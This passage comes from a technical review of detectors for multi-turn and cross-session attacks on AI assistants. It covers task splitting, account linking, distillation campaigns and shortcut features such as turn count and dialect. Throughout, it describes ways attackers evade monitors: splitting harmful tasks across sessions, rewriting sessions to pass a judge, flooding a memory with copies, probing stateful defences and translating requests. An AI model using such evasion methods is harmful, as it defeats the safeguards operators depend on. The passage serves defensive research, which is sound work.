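| CRA-Net | eight numbers per turn | about 73 ms per turn, mostly for the signals | estimated contribution of each signal | after every turn |
| Two-level transformer | text of the latest 24 messages | not reported | attention weights | possible, but not tested |
| SpecGuard | facts found by text matchers | 13.8 ms per turn | rule, turns and matching text | before each reply |
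| Llama Guard 3 | whole transcript | 84 ms for eight turns | a safety label | possible with repeated checks |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | whole transcript | 1 to 3 s | written reasons, if requested | possible with repeated checks |

The explanations differ in how much reviewers can trust them. SpecGuard's record contains the conditions that triggered the alarm. A language model can write a more readable explanation, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the score. Attention weights show which messages the network combined, which is weaker evidence of why it reached its answer. Detailed explanations can also help attackers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the published rules to evade detection, and Mishra and colleagues recommend leaving thresholds and feature definitions out of any explanation given to users.

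The accuracy figures don't show which detector is best, because the researchers used different attacks, harmless conversations and definitions of a positive session. An operator with labelled conversations could test several detectors on the same data. It could also run a fast detector after every turn and send only suspicious sessions to a slower model. If the fast detector flags 5% of sessions, the slower model has 95% fewer to check, but it never checks attacks that the fast detector misses.

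## Linking sessions and accounts

The detectors described so far start afresh with every conversation, so a user can reset them by opening a new one. The caller in the parcel example might learn Dana Reyes's employer on Monday, her building on Tuesday and her working days on Wednesday, in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the disclosure signal had reached 0.55 by the time the chatbot revealed her working days. A conversation that reveals only her working days scores about 0.01, even though the caller already knows the other facts.

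To detect this caller, a system has to keep a record of what each past conversation supplied and link the conversations that belong to the same person. A determined attacker will try to hide that link.

### Whether splitting a task works

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether people get more forbidden help by splitting a task. They divided each of two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into parts with innocent explanations. They gave the parts to nine language models in a single prompt, in successive turns of one conversation, or in separate conversations that shared only the results needed for the next part. They ran each combination of model, goal and format 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

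A run succeeded if its combined output earned at least half the points on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% for single prompts, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate conversations. Refusals also accounted for fewer of the failures in separate conversations. But splitting made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The exact rates depend on the half-marks threshold and on the language model used for scoring, which sometimes scored oddly. It credited GPT-5.6 Sol with a login page free of "demo" labels in 21.7% of phishing runs, although that model never produced a login page. Such errors could not turn an empty result into a success, because only two of the eight points reward the absence of something and success takes at least four.

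Real attackers also split tasks across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80% to 90% of an intrusion. Its operators had presented the steps, over many sessions, as authorised security testing.

### How Magnet adds up sessions

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a list of what each account has obtained. It works in four steps:

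1. Experts choose the attacks they want to detect and list the capabilities that each one requires. A capability might be a piece of code, a document or a set of instructions.
2. A language model reads the assistant's side of each session and marks every capability 1 if the session supplied it and 0 if not. The marks form a vector $v_j$ for session $j$.
3. Magnet joins the vectors with a logical OR, which gives 1 if any session had a 1 in that position. The account's total is $V = v_1 \vee v_2 \vee \dots \vee v_n$.
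4. Magnet compares the total with the requirements of each attack and flags the account if it has a large enough share of them. The operator chooses the share.

Suppose the "attack" is a surprise party, which requires a guest list, an invitation, a menu and a playlist, in that order.

| Session | What the assistant does | Session vector | Account total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | writes a guest list | 1000 | 1000 |
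| 2 | repairs a spreadsheet | 0000 | 1000 |
| 3 | plans a menu | 0010 | 1010 |
| 4 | plans another menu | 0010 | 1010 |
| 5 | writes an invitation | 0100 | 1110 |

With a threshold of 75%, Magnet flags the account after session 5. The spreadsheet doesn't weaken the evidence, and the two menus count only once.

Magnet does not use the user's messages because users can easily disguise their intentions. An attacker can claim to be a student, but the assistant has still produced the code. The drawback is that Magnet treats everyone who obtains the same outputs alike. Someone planning an office lunch might ask for a guest list, a menu and an invitation, just as an attacker might. Isak and Dressman suggest measuring intent separately so that an operator can consider both intent and outputs.

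The OR also makes every mistaken bit permanent. Suppose each harmless session has a 1% chance of setting each of the four bits, independently of the others. The chance that an honest account has at least three bits set is 0.3% after 10 sessions and 91% after 200. Isak and Dressman's claim that harmless sessions add no bits holds only if the model makes no errors and honest users never need the listed capabilities. A real service would probably have to let old bits expire.

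### Three detectors on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other designs. The per-session detector uses a language model to judge whether each session is malicious and does not carry the verdict over to the next. The compression detector searches an account's whole history for the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks, then uses the model to reach one verdict on those messages. All three designs used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

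The test contained 336 scenarios, with harmless material drawn from WildChat and failed attack attempts. Isak and Dressman do not report false-positive rates, but a split of 168 attacks and 168 other scenarios reproduces their precision, recall and F1 scores, so the table includes the false-positive rates that this split implies.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
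|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 0.610 | 1.8% |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 0.818 | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 0.840 | 3.6% |

Using data from earlier sessions clearly helped, since both detectors that did so caught far more attacks than the one that didn't. The difference between those two detectors is much less certain. On the assumed split, Magnet caught five more attacks than the compression detector and raised one fewer false alarm.

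Compression can lose evidence in two ways. A harmless-looking fragment may not make the top 20, even though it would matter once combined with something from a later session. An attacker can also fill the 20 places with copies of one message. Isak and Dressman tested this second weakness by repeating the messages from one session in each of 100 attacks and measuring recall.

| Copies | Compression | Magnet |
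|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Compression failed abruptly at 20 copies, when copies of a single message can fill all of the top 20 places. With fewer copies, it did about as well as Magnet, except in the test without extra copies, and at 15 copies it did better. Removing near-identical messages before choosing the top 20 might fix much of the problem. Magnet's recall also varied, even though repeating a session cannot remove a bit from an OR. The variation probably comes from the model that extracts the capabilities.

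Adding harmless sessions hurt the detectors less. The paper claims in its introduction that these sessions weaken the compression detector, but in its results it describes all three detectors as fairly stable.

Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts, and the experiment covered just two kinds of harm. The simulated attackers kept to one account and did not change their behaviour to avoid detection.

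### A benchmark for attacks across sessions

Azarafrooz's benchmark, released in April 2026, covers more kinds of attack with fewer examples of each. Its 54 scenarios simulate agents in seven roles, such as customer support and software deployment. Each role has a written policy that defines what the agent may do, so an attack is a series of sessions that leads to a breach.

The set has 26 attacks, each of a different type, and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios are routine work, and the other half superficially resemble attacks, such as a long series of ordinary approvals that ends with a request for one more. Each attack scenario contains 22 to 40 messages, of which about four on average belong to the attack.

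Azarafrooz compared three ways of reading these histories, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The session judge reads each session separately and flags the scenario if any session breaks the policy.
- The full-log reader receives every user message in order and gives one verdict.
- The coreset reader receives a ranked list with room for 50 entries. A *coreset* is a small selection that is meant to stand in for a larger set.

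In the original scenarios, every attack included at least one session that violated the policy on its own. Azarafrooz therefore made a second version in which another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the 113 attack sessions that the session judge had flagged. The model had to keep concrete details such as file paths and web addresses, and it had up to six attempts per session. It got 90 of the sessions past the judge.

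| Reader | Original attacks found | Rewritten attacks found | Routine work flagged | Attack-like work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Coreset | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The session judge missed 12 rewritten attacks. The full-log reader caught five of them, mostly where the same tools, files or identities reappeared across sessions, but it missed six attacks that the session judge caught. Azarafrooz attributes those six misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious sessions are overlooked among many that look authorised. All the logs fit within the model's input limit, and the longest filled only 14.8% of it.

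Azarafrooz concludes that a detector needs a small memory that leaves out harmless material. The experiment supports this less strongly than the table suggests, because a list with 50 places can hold every message in a 40-message scenario. The coreset reader may have benefited from the merging of similar messages, their new order, or instructions that differed from the full-log reader's. Testing all three readers with the same instructions and much longer histories would help separate these explanations.

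The sample is also small. For the rewritten attacks, the 95% confidence interval is 54% to 86% for the coreset reader and 32% to 68% for the full log. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the intervals overlap and advises reading the results as directional. All the models tested came from Anthropic, and other companies' models might respond differently to the rewriting.

The full-log prompts used 2.77 million tokens, or about 51,000 per scenario, for a single verdict at the end. Checking a 26-message history after every message would take more than 13 times as many tokens as checking it once at the end if the operator could not reuse earlier computation. A coreset limits the length of the prompt, but whenever the coreset's order changes, the model has to reprocess everything after the change. On average, 44% of the coreset kept its position from one check to the next.

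Azarafrooz gives this stability a 30% weight in a combined score. The full log has no list to reorder, so it automatically gets the maximum stability score. As a result, its combined score on the original attacks is higher than the coreset reader's (0.868 versus 0.775), even though it finds fewer of them and raises more false alarms.

### Linking accounts

An attacker who knows that the provider remembers sessions can open more accounts. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker. It can look for shared payment cards, devices or network addresses, and for accounts that were active at the same times or asked about the same narrow topics.

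A provider can combine these clues by linking any two accounts that share one, then treating all accounts connected by a chain of links as one group. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share a device, all three belong to the same group even though A and C share no clue. The provider can then judge the group as one user. If the three accounts have Magnet totals of 1000, 0100 and 0010, their combined total is 1110.

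Chains of links also spread mistakes. If a university routes 5,000 students through one network address, linking everyone who shares it creates about 12.5 million pairs, nearly all of them wrong. A payment card shared by two accounts is much stronger evidence than an address shared by thousands, so a detector should give rarer clues more weight and rely on weak clues only when several match.

The best-known public example is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes the 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts linked to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that someone was spreading work among them. Anthropic also compared network addresses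 and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators.

Topics also helped connect accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is ordinary, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same capability. The MiniMax accounts moved nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and such a shared change can also reveal coordination.

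The operators had tried to make linking difficult. They bought access from resellers that replaced banned accounts and spread requests across Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. They peaked at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The accounts in the February disclosure averaged fewer than that over their entire campaigns, so a volume limit that caught one operation could miss the other. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude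 and training on the answers. Real people wrote those messages, so their wording and timing would give little sign of automation.

These claims come from a company that competes with the firms it accuses. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that none of the three companies named in February had responded by publication. Anthropic has not described its linking method in enough detail for others to test it, or said how often it links innocent accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new measures had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* also reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that figure is for a classifier that blocks the extraction of Claude's reasoning, not for account linking.

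The skilled groups in Lee's simulation are harder to link because they reuse few devices and addresses, but they leave a clearer trace in their registration dates because they open their accounts closer together. The standard deviation of these dates is 1.4 days for a group with a skill score of 0.9 out of 1 and 8.4 days for a group with a score of 0.4. Real operators could hide this trace by spreading out their registrations. Lee leaves the detection of whole groups to later work.

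### Earlier detectors that kept a history

A similar problem arises with image classifiers, where an attacker who can only submit images may send thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture to find a change that fools the classifier. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes storing a compact code for each image that an account submits. The detector measures the distance between a new image and its nearest neighbours in that history, and flags the account if the distance is unusually small.

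Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) showed the limits of this approach in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. They used a defence's rejections to learn which queries it flagged as too similar, then adjusted later queries accordingly. This raised the attack success rate against several recent defences from almost 0% to almost 100%. Counting near-identical requests to a chat assistant could fail in the same way.

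Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, used people's records to protect a model during training. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half were honest, and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. They then tried to remove the bad labels and trained a safety classifier on the rest.

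One of their methods, called soft PURR, scores each message by combining its own trustworthiness $f(x)$ with the average for the user's other messages, $g$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

If a message has a trustworthiness of 0.6, the user's other messages average 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the message's score is 0.4. A user's poor record lowers the score of a message that looks acceptable by itself.

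The table shows the error rate of the final classifier. "Gaslight" trolls submit only subtle unsafe messages and always label them safe.

| Method | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
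| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all bad labels (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

A user's record helped most when combined with evidence about individual messages. Removing whole users discarded too much, because even trolls supplied some correct labels. But a long record is of little use if the detector misjudges each item in it. Against gaslight trolls, every method in the table for finding bad labels did worse than keeping all the labels.

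Ju and colleagues also tested soft PURR on 527 messages from the public deployment of BlenderBot 3. It again identified poor-quality messages better than a method that judged each message separately. The poor-quality messages included off-topic and nonsensical replies as well as abuse, so the result is little evidence of how well soft PURR detects skilled attackers.

### The price of keeping histories

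A provider can detect patient attackers only if it keeps its records for a long time. In Lee's simulation, investigators eventually label 10% of distillation sessions, with a median delay of 90 days. Under those assumptions, about 99% of the labels arrive more than 30 days after the session. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days could still ban the account, but it could not review what the account had obtained or use those sessions to train a better detector.

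Keeping everything exposes far more honest people than attackers. Stored conversations can contain medical questions, business plans and family disputes, and thieves, employees or courts may later gain access to them. Some of the people affected may not know that the provider holds their words. If Anthropic's allegations about Moonshot and DeepSeek are right, conversations from those two companies' customers, some containing sensitive information, reached Claude without the customers choosing this.

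Linking accounts can also cause harm by putting one person under suspicion for another's behavior, as when relatives share a laptop or strangers use the same library network. The person affected may have no way to find out about the link, let alone dispute it. Customers of a reseller are especially hard to treat fairly, because their requests arrive alongside an attacker's.

Even a provider that accepts these drawbacks will see only part of the traffic. It has no record of conversations that a contract forbids it to store, and it may have little access to those on another company's cloud. An attacker can also use a different provider for each part of a task. Isak and Dressman expect this to work better than staying with one family of models, since the attacker can choose the weakest model for each part. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers to help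 detect what a single provider would miss, but this also spreads information about users, including those it has linked by mistake.

Providers still have strong reasons to keep some memory of past sessions. In Isak and Dressman's test, judging sessions separately missed more than half the attacks, and if a provider retains nothing between sessions, anyone can clear their record by opening a new chat. But this doesn't justify storing every transcript indefinitely. Magnet needs only one bit per capability, so a provider could delete most of the text soon after extracting the vector and keep full conversations only when the total becomes suspicious.

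Under this compromise, if experts add a new capability to the list, the provider cannot check conversations it has already deleted. Without the original text, neither a reviewer nor a user who wants to appeal can tell whether the model recorded a 1 by mistake. The vector is also sensitive, since it may record that a named person obtained part of a weapon or a fraud kit. Letting bits expire after a few months would limit the exposure and the build-up of errors, but an attacker who waited that long could start again with a clean record.

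## What detectors learn by mistake

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, including differences unrelated to attacks. A *nuisance feature* is a property that correlates with the label in that data but does not make a session adversarial. If every attack in a collection is in English and every harmless chat is in French, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising French, but it will then flag every English speaker. The best-documented nuisance feature in conversations is length.

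### Counting turns

Mishra and colleagues ran their weighted sum on 1,800 sessions from CoSafe, the collection of multi-turn attacks. All 750 sessions in the positive class have three user turns, and all 1,050 in the negative class have one. A program that only counts turns ranks the positive session higher in all 787,500 pairs of one positive and one negative session, for an AUROC of 1.000. The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.9999, but this doesn't show that it detects anything beyond the number of turns.

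Drift produced most of that score. A one-turn conversation has no time to leave its opening topic, so its drift is close to zero, while almost any three-turn conversation drifts a little. When Mishra and colleagues removed drift from the sum, the AUROC fell to 0.79, and the threshold that flagged 90% of the positive sessions also flagged every negative one.

The negative class represents ordinary users poorly because many of its sessions are direct attacks that make the harmful request in a single message. With these labels, counting turns works better than having GPT-4o-mini judge the full transcripts, which gave an AUROC of only 0.659. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the positive sessions, GPT-4o-mini also flagged 91% of the negative ones, and many of those flags may have been correct.

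One-turn sessions scored close to zero, so a threshold of 0.018 was enough to separate the classes. But when Mishra and colleagues tried the same threshold on 120 ordinary ShareGPT chats, it flagged all of them.

In the comparison with ShareGPT chats of equal length described earlier, counting turns did no better than guessing. The weighted sum's AUROC was 0.083, so it usually scored the chats higher than the attacks. A threshold that caught 90% of the attacks also flagged 98% of the chats. Drift caused both the near-perfect result and this inverted one, because it reflected the number of turns in the first test and the variety of topics in the second.

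The two groups still differ in source after their lengths are matched. The attacks come from a research collection and the chats from people who chose to share them, so a detector that did well on this comparison might only be recognising where a conversation came from.

### Why deleting the turn count doesn't help

An obvious fix is to withhold the turn count from the detector. Ozmen and Majumdar tried this in PsychoPass, their study of the paths conversations trace through embedding space. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks, with one language model as the attacker and four others as targets. An attack ended as a success once a judge model scored it above 0.8, and counted as a failure if it hadn't succeeded after eight turns. The attacker succeeded in 69.6% of the conversations. Since every conversation was an attack, the classifiers predicted whether the attack would succeed and didn't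 have to tell attackers from ordinary users.

Removing the turn count from the features left the AUROC unchanged at 0.991. Every failed attack ran for exactly eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3. Each extra turn adds a step to the path, so path length carried nearly the same information as the turn count and became the most important feature in its absence. Average step size and other measures that depend on the number of steps can also reveal the turn count.

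Positive sessions were long in CoSafe but short in this dataset. Both patterns are artifacts of data collection. A detector that learned either one would apply an arbitrary rule about length in a live service.

To remove the effect of length, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. They turned messages into vectors using either word counts or a neural embedding model, and tried two kinds of classifier with each. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.70 in all four combinations. With word counts, the most consistent features were the timing of unusually low values and long stretches in which a coordinate of the path kept falling. They interpret the falling stretches as the target model's resistance gradually weakening.

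They then removed turns from the end to see how early this weaker signal appears. The table gives the AUROC of their simpler classifier, which uses word counts, and of Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta.

| Turns available | Path features | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

The first two turns therefore give some information about whether an attack will succeed, but not enough to justify an alarm. Even with six turns, only about three in ten of the attacks that the classifier predicted would succeed did so. The comparison with Llama Guard is also uneven, because Meta trained that model to recognise unsafe content, not to predict which attacks will work. A guard model that correctly labelled all of these conversations as attacks would score 0.5.

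Keeping only conversations of six or more turns also changed which attacks the test covers. About 640 of the 5,240 successful attacks lasted that long, so the controlled results leave out the other 88%, which succeeded in fewer turns. A live monitor can't apply the same filter, because there is no way to know after two turns whether a conversation will reach six.

Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that length accounts for about 95% of the original result. Their calculation assumes that the features follow normal distributions, in which case the AUROC depends on the distance $d'$ between the two classes, measured in standard deviations:

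$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUROC converts to a distance $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives a $d'$ of 3.35, and 0.70 gives 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add up, so shape accounts for $0.74^2 / 3.35^2$, or about 5%, and length for the rest. This is only a rough guide, because the failed attacks all had the same length, which is far from a normal distribution, and the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations.

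### Wording and templates

Detectors can also learn how attacks are phrased. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied *probes*, small classifiers trained on a language model's activations. The probes classified single prompts as malicious or benign with more than 98% accuracy on data like the training data, but did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data, so high accuracy on that data doesn't require understanding harm.

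The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased them to remove the form of the original instructions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as benign.

The rephrasing test is good evidence that the probes responded to the form of the instruction. But it used only harmless content, so a probe that labeled every rephrased prompt benign would have passed. Rephrasing the harmful prompts in the same way would show how many attacks the probes miss without the familiar form.

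Alarming words also misled the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program). When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the language models themselves classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly on each of four collections. The models can therefore tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the probes learned a simpler distinction. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in defences against prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an assistant processes). Those defences relied on the position of an instruction, particular words and the topic.

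Even a detector that receives no text, such as CRA-Net, can learn to recognize a template, because sessions built from the same template produce nearly the same numbers. In the first version of CRA-Bench, the most common user message appeared 200 times. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each of the 75 templates, which cut the most common message to 36 appearances. When they retrained and retested their detectors, the score of the CRA-Net version that had done best on the original sessions fell from 0.993 to 0.829.

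The paper attributes the drop to memorised templates. However, the detector was retrained on the paraphrased sessions, so the result shows that the task became harder for it. A failure of the original detector on new wording would have been stronger evidence of memorisation. Another version of CRA-Net improved from 0.881 to 0.931, so memorised templates can't be the whole explanation.

### Harmless examples that are too easy

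False-positive rates depend on which harmless conversations the researchers chose. The Louisville team's gradient detector nearly always separated attacks from tidy artificial chats, but at the same threshold it flagged more than 90% of real ones. Training a detector only to distinguish bomb-making from holiday planning doesn't teach it to distinguish a novelist's questions about poison from a poisoner's.

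Errors in the attack data can also make a detector look better than it is. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports 200 automated Crescendo attacks, 51 of which crashed. The saved record of each crashed attack contained only the harmful goal, stated in one explicit message. The main results exclude these records because they contain no gradual attack. Including them would have raised the AUROC for single messages from 0.50 to 0.59.

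### Dialect and language

A detector that treats a dialect as a sign of risk will repeatedly flag the same innocent people, whereas false alarms based on length fall on anyone who happens to have a long conversation.

Most of the evidence comes from classifiers that judge single messages for toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The training labels were part of the cause, since annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. The paper also cites an audit in which a widely used toxicity service counted friendly mock insults as hostility and gave many prominent drag queens' accounts higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts.

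Unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain such results. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English. Adding a comparable number of typing errors to standard prompts did not reproduce the effect. The increase in blocking varied by dialect and was close to zero for Indian English. Adjusting a shared threshold may not remove the disparity. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a small demonstration with one toxicity model, the false-positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold.

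Hostility signals carry a similar risk. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American Vernacular English, and wrongly detected joy less often. An operator that used such a classifier to count angry messages over a session would accumulate those errors.

There is much less evidence about whole conversations. SpecGuard's false-positive rate was higher in English than in Chinese, but the negatives in that test were failed attacks, so the difference is weak evidence about ordinary speakers of either language. Other session signals could also favour some groups. A list of English refusal phrases won't match a refusal in Turkish, and people whose dialect the assistant often misunderstands have to rephrase more, which raises their retry count.

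Small differences in the error rate per message can grow over a session. In the earlier example, a filter with independent errors and a 1% error rate per message flagged about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations. If the rate is 2% for some group, the filter flags about 33% of that group's harmless conversations. Errors caused by dialect are unlikely to be independent, since people use the same expressions across messages. The filter may therefore wrongly flag fewer people but flag each of them repeatedly, and a detector that treats repeated flags as persistence would penalize those people most.

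The same dependence on familiar wording can leave people unprotected. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work at the safety vendor Tuteliq, tested five open systems on hateful and harmless messages in eleven languages. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but performance on Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters stayed near chance, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened.

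False-positive rates alone can hide a detector's poor performance in a language. A detector that recognises nothing in a language never raises a false alarm in it, so it appears to treat that language's speakers well even though it misses every attack on them. Operators need both the false-positive and false-negative rates for each language. Lowering the threshold in a language the detector handles badly would catch more harm but silence more harmless speakers, and raising it would do the opposite.

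### Repairing the data

Researchers can remove some shortcuts before training. The simplest method is to give every session the same number of turns, as in CRA-Bench. But replies can still differ in length, and CRA-Net also takes reply length as an input. A baseline given only reply length would show whether it predicts the label, but Mishra and colleagues don't list one.

CRA-Bench's benign twins also control for topic, but such twins control only for the confounds their designer thought of, as the inverted rankings on fact-collecting attacks showed.

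Real chats are harder to match because nobody controls their length. The Louisville team sampled 2,000 multi-turn conversations from WildChat to match the lengths of the human-written attacks. Of these, 740 had two or three user messages, 680 were of medium length and 580 were long. This makes the comparison fairer while keeping the messiness of real use.

*Balanced batches* apply the same idea during training, when a network learns from a small group of sessions at a time. Suppose the data contains 100 short sessions, of which 20 are attacks, and 100 long ones, of which 80 are attacks. A detector that flags every long session is right 80% of the time. If each length group instead supplies 20 attacks and 20 harmless sessions, the same rule is right only half the time, so the network has to learn other differences between attacks and harmless sessions. Any one balanced selection leaves out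 120 of the 200 sessions. The method can't work on CoSafe, where no length group contains both classes.

Correcting a detector's reliance on particular words requires harmless examples that look like attacks. Hu and colleagues included artificial harmless conversations with the length, topic shifts and growing complexity of jailbreaks. *CAPTURE* (2025), a study of prompt injection, used GPT-4o to write harmless requests containing words known to cause false alarms, and added 339 of them to the training data. Such examples may help only with similar inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that they fixed false alarms on those inputs, but most false alarms on harmless security-related prompts from public collections remained. A detector can learn that "kill" is harmless next to "Python process" and still wrongly flag a system administrator's next question.

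Researchers can check the result with a baseline that uses only the nuisance feature, whatever they do to the data. The table compares turn counting with the weighted sum on three sets of sessions. The WildChat set has 59 escalating sessions, identified by moderation flags, and 59 harmless ones.

| Sessions | AUROC, turn count only | AUROC, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| CoSafe, original classes | 1.000 | 0.9999 |
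| CoSafe attacks and ShareGPT chats of equal length | about 0.50 | 0.083 |
| WildChat | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The weighted sum never outperforms the turn count. Mishra and colleagues consider the WildChat sample too small to support conclusions about transfer, but even a sample this size can indicate that a detector may add nothing beyond the turn count. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equal session lengths and using the difference to measure how much a detector relies on length. Other shortcuts can be tested the same way, for example by predicting the label from a session's language or the collection it came from.

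When researchers compare languages, chance produces a measured gap between the best- and worst-served groups even if the detector treats all of them equally. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 5% in each of eleven languages and researchers test 200 harmless conversations per language. Random variation alone would produce an average gap of about five percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue for correcting the gap for chance and using larger test sets.

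### When length is a real sign

Removing all information about conversation length may also remove useful evidence. Wearing down an assistant takes several turns, and *MultiBreak* (2026) found that attacks with more turns succeeded more often. In PsychoPass, however, the successful attacks were short because the attacker stopped as soon as it got what it wanted. Each service therefore has to measure how length relates to attacks in its own traffic.

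One solution is to measure the behaviour that makes length suspicious. A student working on an essay and an attacker resubmitting a refused request may both take forty turns, but only the attacker repeatedly retries dangerous requests. A detector that receives these retries as an input has less need for the turn count.

An operator can also separate the evidence in a session's length from the evidence in its content. It trains the detector on sessions of equal length, so that the score reflects what happened in the conversation, and then adjusts for how common attacks are at each length. Suppose attacks make up 0.1% of short sessions and 1% of long ones, and a certain pattern is 50 times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions of the same length. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives a 5% chance that a short session with the pattern is an attack and a 34% chance for a long one. The operator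 can inspect and correct the two attack rates, which it couldn't do if a neural network had learned them from someone else's data. These rates are hard to estimate, though, because an operator learns of only some of the attacks on its service.

The scoring rule can also make a detector sensitive to conversation length. Many detectors use the highest score reached at any turn, and a long harmless conversation has more chances to produce one high score by accident. This is one reason the Louisville researchers recommend thresholds that depend on length.

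Language presents a similar dilemma with higher stakes. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data raised the rate of successful jailbreaks from under 1% to 79%. Attackers therefore have a reason to use those languages, and on some services a message in one of them may be more likely to come from an attacker. Treating the language as evidence would put every ordinary speaker under suspicion because a few attackers use translation tools. An operator could instead translate the conversation and judge its content. This addresses the reason attackers switch languages, but translation errors would still affect the same ordinary speakers.

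## Gradient reversal: training a detector to ignore nuisance features

*Gradient reversal* changes what a network retains from its training data, whereas balancing removes a shortcut by changing which sessions are in that data. A second classifier is trained to predict the nuisance feature from the network's internal representation, and training alters the representation to make that prediction harder.

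*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal for image classifiers that have labels for one kind of image but must work on another. In one test, a network trained on plain handwritten digits had to classify digits blended into colour photographs. Training on the plain digits alone gave 57.5% accuracy. Adding unlabelled blended digits and using gradient reversal gave 81.5%, and training on labelled blended digits gave 98.9%. The method failed when the test images were photographs of house numbers, which differ much more from handwriting.

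### One encoder, two classifiers

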